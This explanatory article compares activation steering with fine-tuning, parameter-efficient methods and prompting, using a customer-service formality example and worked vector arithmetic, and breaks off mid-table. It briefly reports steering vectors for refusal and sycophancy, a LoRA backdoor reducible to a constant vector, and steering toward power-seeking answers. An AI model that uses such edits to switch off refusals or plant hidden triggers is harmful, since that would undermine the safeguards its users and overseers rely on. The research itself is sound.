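# Activation steering compared with fine-tuning, parameter-efficient methods and prompting

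## Four ways to change what a trained language model does

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually want to change what a trained model does, for example to make it write in another tone or do one narrow task well. Adaptation means changing a trained model's behavior to meet a new requirement like these.

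Full fine-tuning trains the model further and may change all of its weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of added or selected parameters and keeps the rest frozen. Prompting changes the input text. Activation steering alters the activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it turns input into output, and leaves the weights and the text unchanged. Researchers have recently argued over whether steering belongs on this list, since they long used it mainly to study models. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, because they define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, whatever the mechanism.

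Suppose a company uses an open model to answer its customers. The answers are correct but too chatty ("Hey, no worries, we'll get that sorted!"), and the company wants to make them more formal without changing anything else. It could use any of the four methods, which differ in what it has to collect beforehand, what it has to store, and when the change takes effect.

### One token's way through a transformer

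Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole computation, which is short enough to follow for a single token. Suppose a customer has written "My parcel is late" and the model has reached "late".

The model first looks up the token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The token's row is a vector, h, of d numbers, where d is 1,600 in GPT-2-XL and 12,288 in GPT-3. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The term "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

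The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with two parts. The first part is attention, which moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position i, a head gives every position j up to and including i a weight aᵢⱼ. These weights add up to 1, and the head's output is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M hⱼ

where hⱼ is the residual-stream vector at position j and M is a matrix that belongs to the head. At "late", some head might put most of its weight on "parcel", so that the vector for "late" now also carries information about what is late. The model adds the outputs of all the heads to h.

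The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call the feed-forward network. It works on one position at a time. It multiplies h by a matrix W₁, applies a simple non-linear function g to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix W₂, and adds the result back:

h becomes h + W₂ g(W₁h)

Models also rescale the vector before each part, which does not affect the outline. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns h into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

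All the matrices in this account are weights, which are the same for every customer and every message. The vectors are activations, which the model computes afresh for each token it processes. Ferrando and colleagues also call activations "representations", and other papers call them "hidden states".

Because each part of a layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything earlier parts have added. The stream itself does no processing. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, in which information persists unless a later layer removes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) goes further, stating as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions. A steering vector added at layer 15 therefore reaches every later layer, and attention can carry its effects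 to every later token.

A person can intervene in three places: the input, the weights and the activations. Ostermann and colleagues compare the weights to a landscape and a run of the model to a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering pushes the path sideways as it goes. This comparison sorts methods by where the intervention happens, not by where its effects appear. New weights or a new prompt also change the activations, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. Otherwise the output could not change. Steering edits the activations directly.

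### Full fine-tuning and human feedback

To fine-tune its model, the company would gather many customer messages, have its staff write a formal reply to each, and continue training the model on the pairs. Training adjusts the existing weights, Φ, in many small steps to make the formal replies more probable, and ends at Φ + ΔΦ. The change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ itself. This is the main objection Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) raise in *LoRA*. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, each adapted version is another file of about 350 gigabytes.

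The company therefore stores a second complete model. After training, running the model requires no extra step, and the new weights apply to every message. If the company also uses the model to write breezy advertising copy, it will need to keep the old version too.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a variant of fine-tuning that uses human preferences as a training signal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations, with about 13,000 training prompts. Next they had people rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, called the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally they used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to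 fine-tune the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the formality example, staff would rank draft replies by how appropriate their tone is, and the reward model would learn to score tone from those rankings.

The architecture stayed the same, so the gains came from the new weights alone. In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size. But scores fell on several public benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension and one for translation from French, until Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on the original training data back in. Such a drop is a side effect, a change in behaviour that the adaptation was not meant to cause. The company faces the same risk when it retrains every weight to change the tone.

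### Training a small part

PEFT uses the same training data and procedure as full fine-tuning but trains fewer parameters. The company could use the same pairs of messages and formal replies. It would keep one copy of the base model, plus a small file of trained parameters for the customer-service desk.

Adapters are small modules added between the existing parts of the network. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) puts two in each layer, one after attention and one after the MLP. An adapter projects its d-dimensional input down to a much smaller number of dimensions m, applies a non-linear function, projects back up to d, and adds the result to its input. It has 2md + d + m parameters, so the choice of m sets its size. Before training, an adapter barely changes its input. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, BERT with adapters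 scored 80.0 on average, against 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The adapters had 3.6% as many parameters as the model, which is small by present standards at 330 million. The adapters stay in place when the model runs, adding computation to each layer.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weight matrices themselves, but only in a restricted way. Let W be a weight matrix with p rows and q columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with p rows and r columns and A with r rows and q columns, where the rank r is far smaller than p or q. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the adapted model uses W + BA wherever the original used W. For an input x, the output Wx becomes

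Wx + BAx

A GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows and columns contains about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together contain 98,304. B starts at zero, so the model begins training with its original behaviour. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 at this rank, which reduced the file they had to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The company can keep B and A separate, or it can compute W + BA once and save the result so that the model runs at its original speed. It can later recover W by subtracting BA.

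Soft prompts are trained vectors placed before the input in place of words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze the whole model and trained only these vectors. The vectors can take any values, whereas an ordinary prompt is limited to the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary, so training can find a prefix that no sentence would produce. For the 11-billion-parameter version of the T5 model, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. With longer soft prompts, this largest version matched full fine-tuning on a standard benchmark, though smaller versions did not.

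These categories are rough, and soft prompts are hard to place. Ostermann and colleagues classify them as PEFT because they have to be trained. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, list them separately, as interventions on token embeddings. Both classifications are reasonable, since the frozen model processes a trained soft prompt exactly as it would process text.

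### Changing the input

With prompting, the company writes an instruction, such as "Reply in formal English and do not use contractions", and its software places this before each customer's message. The company trains nothing and stores only the line of text. The instruction's tokens have their own residual streams, and attention heads at later positions draw on these when the model composes the reply. If the software leaves the instruction out of the next conversation, the model returns to its old tone.

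In-context learning puts examples of the task in the prompt. Here the company might include five customer messages, each with a good formal reply, as a pattern for the model to continue. Some authors, including Ostermann and colleagues, also use the term for plain instructions without examples. The word "learning" can mislead, because no weights change and nothing carries over to a conversation that lacks the examples.

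Instructions and examples both take up room in the text that the model can process at once, and results can shift with the wording or with the order of the examples. The company also has only indirect control over tone. It can ask for "very formal" or "somewhat formal" replies, but how far the tone moves depends on how the model responds to the phrase.

### Changing the activations

For steering, the company needs a steering vector v, a direction that makes formal language more likely when someone adds it to the activations. One common way to get it is to run the model on formal and informal text and subtract the average activation on the second from the average on the first. The vector has d numbers, like the residual stream. While the model writes a reply, the software intervenes at a chosen layer, where

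h becomes h + αv

and the rest of the computation goes on as usual. The number α is the steering strength. A larger α pushes harder towards formality, a negative one pushes towards informality, and at zero the company has its original model back. It stores v, α and a note of the layer. The weights and the customer's message stay as they were, and the change exists only while the model runs with the addition switched on.

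Turner and colleagues gave an early demonstration with almost no data. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, multiplied it by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations while it continued other text. After "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In a more systematic test, they steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings. At the best layer, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. The test is lenient, since a continuation can contain such a word and still be poor text, but it shows that adding one vector can change the output substantially. In 2024, Konen and colleagues extended the approach to style, including formality and emotional tone.

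The boundary between steering and PEFT is also unclear. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small function that edits activations while the model's weights stay frozen. Ostermann and colleagues class it as steering because it changes activations. It could equally be classed as PEFT because it learns the change through training, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that methods of this sort minimise a standard fine-tuning loss.

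Steering grew out of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers altered activations to find out what a given part of the network encoded, and in 2017 Radford and colleagues found that fixing the value of a single unit in a text-generating network set the sentiment of the text. Comparisons with the established methods came later. Wu and colleagues evaluated a range of steering methods in 2025, but Ostermann and colleagues note that most work of this kind compared steering methods with one another or with prompting, with only limited comparison to fine-tuning or PEFT. Several papers widened the comparison in 2026. Ostermann and colleagues use published results to rate all four families on eight criteria, and call their ratings indicative. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* relates fine-tuning and trained activation edits mathematically. Gröger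 and colleagues compared a trained constant vector added at each layer with LoRA, full fine-tuning and in-context learning, in new experiments on 18 models, the largest with roughly 27 billion parameters.

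## How steering vectors are made and applied

Researchers find a model's direction for a trait such as formality by subtracting one set of recorded activations from another, by training a vector on examples, or by taking a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations down into parts. All these methods rely on assumptions about how a model stores information.

### Concepts as directions

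According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents high-level concepts, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in its activation space. An activation is then roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews the evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of place and time in language models. Marks and Tegmark could tell true statements from false ones on many topics with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation.

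A probe shows only that a person can read a concept off the activations. For steering, adding the direction must also change what the model does. Park and colleagues put this requirement into a formal definition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. Let ℓ be the model's vector for the text so far, and let m be an attribute that the output may or may not have. If a vector u represents m, then adding a positive multiple of it must make the attribute more probable:

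Pr(m = 1 | ℓ + αu) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ)

How far the hypothesis holds is still open, partly because people mean different things by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that a linear function can read them out. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to known exceptions, citing work on features that a single direction cannot represent, and to the highly non-linear behaviour of transformers in general.

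Even perfectly linear features can interfere with one another. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a model probably needs many more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents them along directions that are only nearly at right angles. If two directions are 85 degrees apart, for example, a push of length 3 along one also moves the activation by about 0.26 along the other.

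Steering can work even if the full hypothesis is false. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is stable and common enough for interventions to work in practice. For the company, this means that adding a particular vector at some layer shifts the tone predictably. The company can test this for formality without knowing how the model represents anything else.

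### Subtracting activations

Activation Addition, the method behind the "Love" and "Hate" example, needs only one pair of prompts. The company might use "I write in formal English" and "I write in casual English". Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the activations entering a chosen layer. They subtract one set from the other to get a difference vector for each token position. To steer the model's response to a user's prompt, they run the model up to the same layer, multiply the difference vectors by the steering strength, add them to the activations at the start of the prompt, and let the model continue.

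The single-pair method needs no labelled dataset and no training. But two prompts usually differ in more than the intended trait, and the vector contains every difference between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reported in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that the method does not work consistently across behaviours and is sensitive to the prompts. They averaged over hundreds of pairs instead.

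Suppose that activations had only three numbers. Two formal texts give (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), and two informal texts give (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The formal average is (2, 1, 1) and the informal average is (0, 1, 1), so the difference in means is

v = (2, 0, 0)

While the model writes a reply, it computes the activation h = (0.5, 2, 1). With a steering strength of 1.5, the software adds (3, 0, 0) and passes (3.5, 2, 1) to the next layer. If the company had used only the first text of each kind, its vector would have been (3, −1, 0), where the −1 is unrelated to formality. The second pair's difference is (1, 1, 0), so averaging the two differences cancels the −1.

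Contrastive Activation Addition builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions with two options. One option shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The company could write a few hundred questions of the form "A customer's parcel is late. Which reply do you send?", each with a formal and a chatty reply. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same options, and differ only in the answer letter at the end. If p is the question, c⁺ the letter of the formal reply and c⁻ the letter of the chatty one, then

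v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

where a is the activation at the answer letter in the chosen layer, and the sum runs over all N questions. Since each question appears on both sides, its subject matter largely drops out. The letters themselves also leave a trace, because activations for "A" always differ from those for "B". If the formal reply is option A about as often as option B, this difference should average out too.

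The vector comes from the moment when the model picks a letter, but the company wants to use it while the model writes whole replies. Panickssery and colleagues also tested their vectors on open-ended questions, adding the vectors at every position after the user's prompt. GPT-4 rated the answers, and the ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal.

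Someone still has to write the contrasting examples. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, automate this step for any dataset of questions with known answers. They run the model on the training questions, sort its answers into right and wrong, and build the two sets of prompts from the result. Suppose the model correctly answers that a tiger's fur is orange, but names London as the capital of France. Their three variants use these answers as follows:

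| Variant | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiple choice | The tiger question with all its options | The France question with all its options |
| Introspective, all questions | The tiger question with "Orange" | The France question with "London" |
| Introspective, wrong answers only | The France question with "Paris" | The France question with "London" |

The software records the activation at the last token of each prompt and takes the difference in means. Only the wrong-answers-only variant compares two answers to the same question, as Contrastive Activation Addition does. The other variants compare answers to different questions, such as one about tigers and one about France, so they need many questions for the differences in subject matter to average out. Every variant requires a dataset that marks some answers as correct. To steer toward formality, the company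 would have to mark the formal reply to each question as correct.

Steering vectors can also come from probes trained on labelled activations. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole et al., 2026) compares two kinds of probe with the difference in means. Logistic regression finds the weighted sum of the activation's numbers that best separates the two classes, and its weights serve as the steering vector. A Recursive Feature Machine fits a non-linear predictor of the label, then finds the direction in activation space along which the predictor's output changes most.

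### Training the edit

Computing a vector by subtraction does not test how it affects the model's output, so a vector can separate formal text from informal text very well and still have little effect on the replies. The alternative is to train the edit, a small set of numbers, until the frozen model produces the desired text.

The simplest version is to train one vector and add it at a chosen layer. Turner and colleagues report that in 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, to find vectors that made a frozen model reproduce a given sentence almost exactly. Each vector needed its own training run.

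ReFT trains an edit that depends on the activation it receives. The main version in *ReFT* (2024), called LoReFT, replaces h with

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R and W are matrices with r rows and d columns, and b is a vector of r numbers, where the rank r is much smaller than d. The rows of R have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they define r directions in activation space. Rh gives the current position of h along these directions, and Wh + b gives a new position computed from h. The formula replaces the current position with the new one and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

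In the three-number example, let r = 1, R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 0.5, 0) and b = 2. For h = (0.5, 2, 1), the new first number is 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3, so the edit gives (3, 2, 1). If the first number had been 5, the edit would have lowered it to 3, whereas the earlier steering vector would have raised it to 8. If W equals R, then Wh and Rh cancel and the edit becomes h + Rᵀb, which adds a constant vector exactly as a steering vector does.

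LoReFT's design comes from an interpretability experiment. To test whether a model encodes a concept along certain directions, researchers run the model on two inputs and replace the first input's activation values along those directions with the second's. If the output changes as expected, those directions play a causal role. LoReFT keeps the replacement step but learns the new values, so it needs no second input.

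Training adjusts only R, W and b. For a prompt x and a desired output with tokens y₁ to yₘ, it minimises

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the edited model gives to each correct next token. This is the standard fine-tuning loss, so the company could train on the same customer messages and formal replies. Some researchers train the edit to imitate the effect of a prompt instead.

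A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the right-angle condition and the subtraction of Rh:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

At rank 1, W₂ is a single direction, and W₁h + b is a single number that sets how much of that direction to add. Training therefore determines both the direction and the rule for its strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced another rank-1 method, ReFT-r1, which learns to detect a concept and steer towards it at the same time.

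Higher ranks allow more complicated edits but require more parameters. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), ReFT is often effective from rank 4. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, rank-4 LoReFT trains 32,772 parameters at each edited layer, compared with 4,096 for a single vector.

### Raising a feature in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE starts from a large collection of activations with no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the standard design, an encoder first computes a value for every feature:

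f = ReLU(Eh + e)

E is a trained matrix, e is a trained vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from these values:

ĥ = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + c

where uⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j and c is a constant vector. Training keeps ĥ close to h and penalises large feature values, so that most are zero for any given token. Other designs simply keep a fixed number of the largest values.

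Nobody tells the SAE which features to find. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature has a high value and gives it a label. The company would search these labels for something like "formal correspondence". To steer with feature j, the software raises its value by some amount δ. The decoder's output is a sum, so it changes by exactly δuⱼ, and the software can make the same change to the original activation:

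h becomes h + δuⱼ

Adding this to h is safer than replacing h with the edited ĥ, which would also lose any part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Once the company has chosen a feature, steering with an SAE is ordinary vector addition. For example, if the formality feature has the direction (1, 0, 0) and the value 0.5 for the activation (0.5, 2, 1), raising the value to 3.5 gives (3.5, 2, 1), the same result as the difference in means.

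Choosing the feature is harder, because a feature's label describes the texts on which it is active, and raising the feature may not make the model write such texts. Ostermann and colleagues cite work by Arad and colleagues, who improved SAE steering by selecting features more carefully. Wu and colleagues found SAEs uncompetitive with other steering methods, a finding that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes. The company may also find no SAE for its model. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, note that pretrained SAEs exist for only a few model families, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

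### Choosing the layer, the positions and the strength

After making a steering vector, developers still have to decide where to add it and how much to add. These settings can matter as much as the vector itself, and in practice developers find them by trial and error.

Researchers usually steer at layers near the middle of the model. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Cui and Chen found a similar peak around layer 14 in 32-layer models. They suggest that early layers are still processing the question and late layers are already selecting an answer letter. Turner and colleagues also recommend middle layers, but their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2-XL. ReFT instead edits a set of layers chosen by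 tuning, and Hsu and colleagues edit the residual stream after every layer.

Methods differ in which token positions they edit. Activation Addition edits the start of the prompt, and Contrastive Activation Addition edits every position after the prompt. ReFT edits a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, so the extra computation doesn't grow with prompt length. Edits confined to the prompt can affect the reply only through attention, while edits at every generated token affect each one directly.

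Strength involves a trade-off. If it is too low, the tone barely changes. Panickssery and colleagues limited how high it could go because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse when it was too high. Strength values also can't be compared directly across methods. Hsu and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1, so the same edit in the worked example would have a strength of 3. With an unscaled difference in means, a strength of 1 moves the average informal activation, (0, 1, 1), exactly onto the average formal one, (2, 1, 1). Cui and Chen recommend a value of about 1 for vectors of this kind. For Activation Addition, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues usually searched between 3 and 20, according to the revised text of *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (2023). Their values are likely larger in part because the method edits only the first few positions.

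The standard way to tune these settings is a grid search. The company would list some layers and strengths, generate replies with each combination, and have a person or a language model score them. Cui and Chen automate the search, trying layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32 on validation questions kept separate from the final test. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer on the same kind of held-out test questions they used to measure the effect. This may slightly inflate their results, although the best layers were similar for every behaviour.

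Cui and Chen's automated search scored performance only on the target task. For sycophancy, it chose steering strengths as high as 32, and the models then did worse on unrelated knowledge questions. The company should therefore score replies for accuracy as well as tone.

### Strengths that vary with the text

With a fixed strength, steering shifts the activation at every token by the same amount. A reply that is already formal gets the same shift toward formality as a chatty one, and so do order numbers and addresses that should stay exactly as they are. Several methods instead compute the strength from the activation.

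Feng and colleagues do this by scaling individual numbers within an activation. They compare pairs of good and bad answers and count how often each number is higher for the good one. In the worked example, the first number is higher in both formal texts than in their informal partners, while the second is lower in one pair and higher in the other. Their method, AUSteer, would select the first number and multiply it by a factor that depends on how consistent the difference is. It edits at most 100 numbers. Because it multiplies, each change is proportional to the number's current value, and a number at zero stays at zero.

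Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), the method of Hsu and colleagues, keeps a fixed direction d at each layer and learns when to use it. A trained sensing vector turns the current activation into a strength. If s is the part of this vector that multiplies the activation and t is its last number, the edit is

h becomes h + (s·h + t)d

where s·h is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in s and h. Suppose d = (1, 0, 0), s = (−1, 0, 0) and t = 3.5. For h = (0.5, 2, 1) the strength is 3, and the result is (3.5, 2, 1). For an activation that is already formal, (3, 2, 1), the strength is only 0.5, and the result is the same. Training may of course arrive at a quite different rule. The formula is that of DiReFT at rank 1, except that the direction comes from a probe and stays fixed.

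For most of their tasks, Hsu and colleagues extracted the direction from 200 labelled prompts and trained the sensing vectors on ten prompts with sample completions. The completions showed the desired behaviour, which the prompts did not mention. In one task, each prompt was a programming problem and each completion solved it in C++. Every sensing vector starts at zero, so the model behaves normally at first. Training minimises the same next-token loss as ReFT and replaces the grid search for a strength. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning took 195 seconds on average, compared with 3,910 seconds for the search. A full grid search over separate strengths for each layer is impractical, since ten candidate values at each of 32 layers make 10³² combinations.

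Varying the steering strength within an output allows edits that no fixed strength can produce. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return two edited versions and an exact copy of a document, each in its own field. They tried to steer one edited version towards negative sentiment and the other towards positive, using a single direction at each layer. CLAS could switch the sign of the strength partway through the output and leave the copy almost unchanged. With a fixed strength, both edited versions shifted towards the same sentiment, and large values often broke the format.

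Training the steering strength makes it harder to tell what the direction contributes. Turner and colleagues take the success of activation addition as evidence that models represent features linearly. Hsu and colleagues' results fit this view when the strength was fixed, since random directions rarely steered the model. But once they trained the strength, random directions did about as well as probe directions on six of their 11 tasks. A direction can therefore be useful for steering without representing the concept, if training has found a good rule for when to add it and how much.

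## Where steering and weight updates are equivalent and where they differ

Steering leaves the weights alone, but in its simplest form it has exactly the same effect as changing some of them. Many matrices in a transformer come with a bias, a vector b that the model adds after multiplying by the matrix, so that an input h gives Wh + b. The numbers in b are weights like any others. If the company adds its formality vector v to this output with steering strength α, then

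Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

The left side is the original computation followed by steering, and the right side uses the same matrix with a different bias and no steering. The two are equal for every input, so the rest of the computation is also the same.

The identity also applies to steering in the residual stream. A layer's MLP ends by multiplying by W₂, adding a bias b, and adding the result to the stream. Adding αv to the stream after layer 15 is therefore the same as adding αv to b in that layer, unless the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it. In the worked example, where αv was (3, 0, 0), the company would raise the first number of b by 3. If the model has no bias there, b is zero and αv becomes the whole bias. The company could save the edited model as an ordinary model file and run it without any steering software.

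### One formula for three methods

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to describe steering, LoRA and local weight fine-tuning, which trains a chosen part of the model's weights, with a single formula. Each method replaces Wh + b with

(W + α₁ΔW)h + (b + α₂Δb)

and the methods differ in whether they change W, b or both. For a matrix with p rows and q columns, and a LoRA of rank r:

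| Method | New output | Change in the activation | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weight fine-tuning | (W + αΔW)h + (b + αΔb) | α(ΔWh + Δb) | pq + p |
| LoRA | (W + αBA)h + b | αBAh | r(p + q) |
| Steering vector | Wh + (b + αΔb) | αΔb | p |

The α in every row means that the strength of a finished LoRA or weight update can be adjusted too, and Xu and colleagues found that all three methods respond similarly to this adjustment. Any change to W and b fits the formula, so the fit alone shows little about how alike the methods are. The important difference is in the third column, where h appears for LoRA and weight updates but not for steering.

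A rank-1 LoRA in two dimensions shows the difference. Let B be the column (2, 0) and A the row (0, 1). Then Ah is the second number of h, and the LoRA adds that number times (2, 0). Let the steering vector also be (2, 0), with strength 1.

| Activation h | Shift from LoRA | Shift from steering |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (6, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |

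Steering and a rank-one LoRA both push the activation along the same line. With LoRA, the size and sign of the push depend on the activation h through Ah, so the push can vanish or reverse. The two methods would agree everywhere only if Ah were the same for every token. The company could therefore, in principle, use a LoRA to make a greeting more formal without changing an order number. At higher ranks, the direction of the LoRA's push can also vary.

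### When a constant push is enough

A LoRA's effect on activations can depend on the input, but after training it may not. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that generalise surprisingly far, applying the consequences of facts scattered through their training data to quite different questions. They found that in many of the published cases, the LoRA essentially adds a constant vector that points towards a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same generalisation. This held even for a backdoor, which would seem to need an input-dependent edit because the behaviour is supposed to appear only in response to a trigger. These results concern a particular kind of task, so they do not show that LoRAs in general reduce to constant vectors.

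Xu and colleagues compared the three forms by editing one layer of Gemma 2 9B. On a classification task about psychopathic tendencies, the unmodified model scored 50%, local weight fine-tuning 100%, LoRA 99% to 100%, and a trained vector 97% to 99%, depending on the training objective. A difference-in-means vector scored 53%. It has the same mathematical form as the trained vector, so the gap of more than 40 points comes entirely from how they obtained each vector. The gap was smaller for open-ended answers about seeking power, which a language model rated from 0 to 4. The difference-in-means vector scored 2.95 on these, compared with 3.30 to 3.62 for the trained vectors and 1.87 for the unmodified model.

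These traits are narrow, so adding the same vector may work for almost every input. The identity shows what the right vector can do, but subtraction may not produce that vector.

### Where the identity stops holding

A bias acts on every token in every conversation, but steering methods often edit only some positions, as Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition do. No single bias can reproduce such an edit, because the matrix and its bias are the same at all positions.

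Conditional steering breaks the equivalence in the same way. If the company steers towards formality only when a customer writes about a complaint, the steering acts like a new bias within each steered conversation, but the system as a whole switches between two models depending on the text. The company could imitate this by storing two sets of biases and choosing between them, but that would be effectively the same as conditional steering.

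Strengths that depend on the activation lead to a less obvious result. CLAS, the method of Hsu and colleagues, adds (s·h + t)d to the residual stream. If I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, the edited activation is

h + (s·h + t)d = (I + dsᵀ)h + td

Here dsᵀ is a rank-1 matrix, like BA in a rank-1 LoRA, and td is a bias. But the model has no weight matrix at this point to add dsᵀ to. The residual stream passes unchanged from one layer to the next, so the identity matrix I takes the place of W, and I is a fixed part of the architecture with no trainable parameters. A steering method whose added vector depends on the activation can therefore have an effect that no change to that layer's existing weights reproduces exactly.

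### Training only the biases

Researchers were training biases as a form of PEFT before the recent work on steering. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained only BERT's biases and a small classifier on top, and froze everything else. The biases make up 0.08% of BERT-large's parameters. On GLUE validation data, this method averaged 84.2, against 84.1 for the paper's own runs of full fine-tuning and 84.8 for published ones. On the test data, it was slightly behind full fine-tuning, at 80.9 against 81.5 to 81.8.

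Training the biases also worked better than training the same number of randomly chosen parameters, scoring 82.4 compared with 78.5 in the smaller version of BERT. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, bias training beat full fine-tuning when there was little training data but fell behind as the amount grew.

The effect of a bias depends on where it is added. An attention head scores each token it can look at by taking the dot product of that token's key vector and the current token's query vector, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. A constant added to all the keys adds the same amount to every score, and softmax cancels it. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that training left the key biases unchanged, while the query biases and those in the first half of the MLP changed most. Inside the MLP, a bias is added before a non-linear function, so its effect on the output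 depends on the input. BitFit trains biases in all these places, so it can do more than a single vector added to the residual stream.

Ben-Zaken and colleagues took their results as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) makes a similar case for mathematics. Steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning nearly matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning across most pairs of models and datasets, and LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. The paper explains this by assuming that a steering vector can amplify existing features but cannot create new ones. Its results fit that assumption but do not test it separately.

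### PEFT as edits to activations

The identity expresses steering as a weight change. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) does the reverse and expresses PEFT methods as changes to activations. In its account, each method learns a change Δh and combines it with an activation h inside the frozen model. The methods differ in which activation they change, how they compute Δh, and how they combine it with h.

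Adapters fit this account immediately, since they add their output to an activation. For LoRA, h is the output of the matrix and Δh is BAx, where x is the matrix's input. Prefix tuning takes more work. This method puts trained vectors before the keys and values in every layer's attention (the values are the vectors that a head averages). Because a head's weights add up to 1, its attention splits between the prefix and the text. If λ is the share that goes to the prefix, the head's output becomes

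(1 − λ)h + λΔh

where h is the output without the prefix and Δh is the weighted average of the prefix's own values. If a head gives the prefix 20% of its attention, for example, the result is 80% of the original output plus 20% of Δh. Both λ and Δh depend on the current token, though Δh does not depend on the rest of the text.

| Method | Change Δh | Δh depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | W₂ f(W₁h) | The activation it edits | h + Δh |
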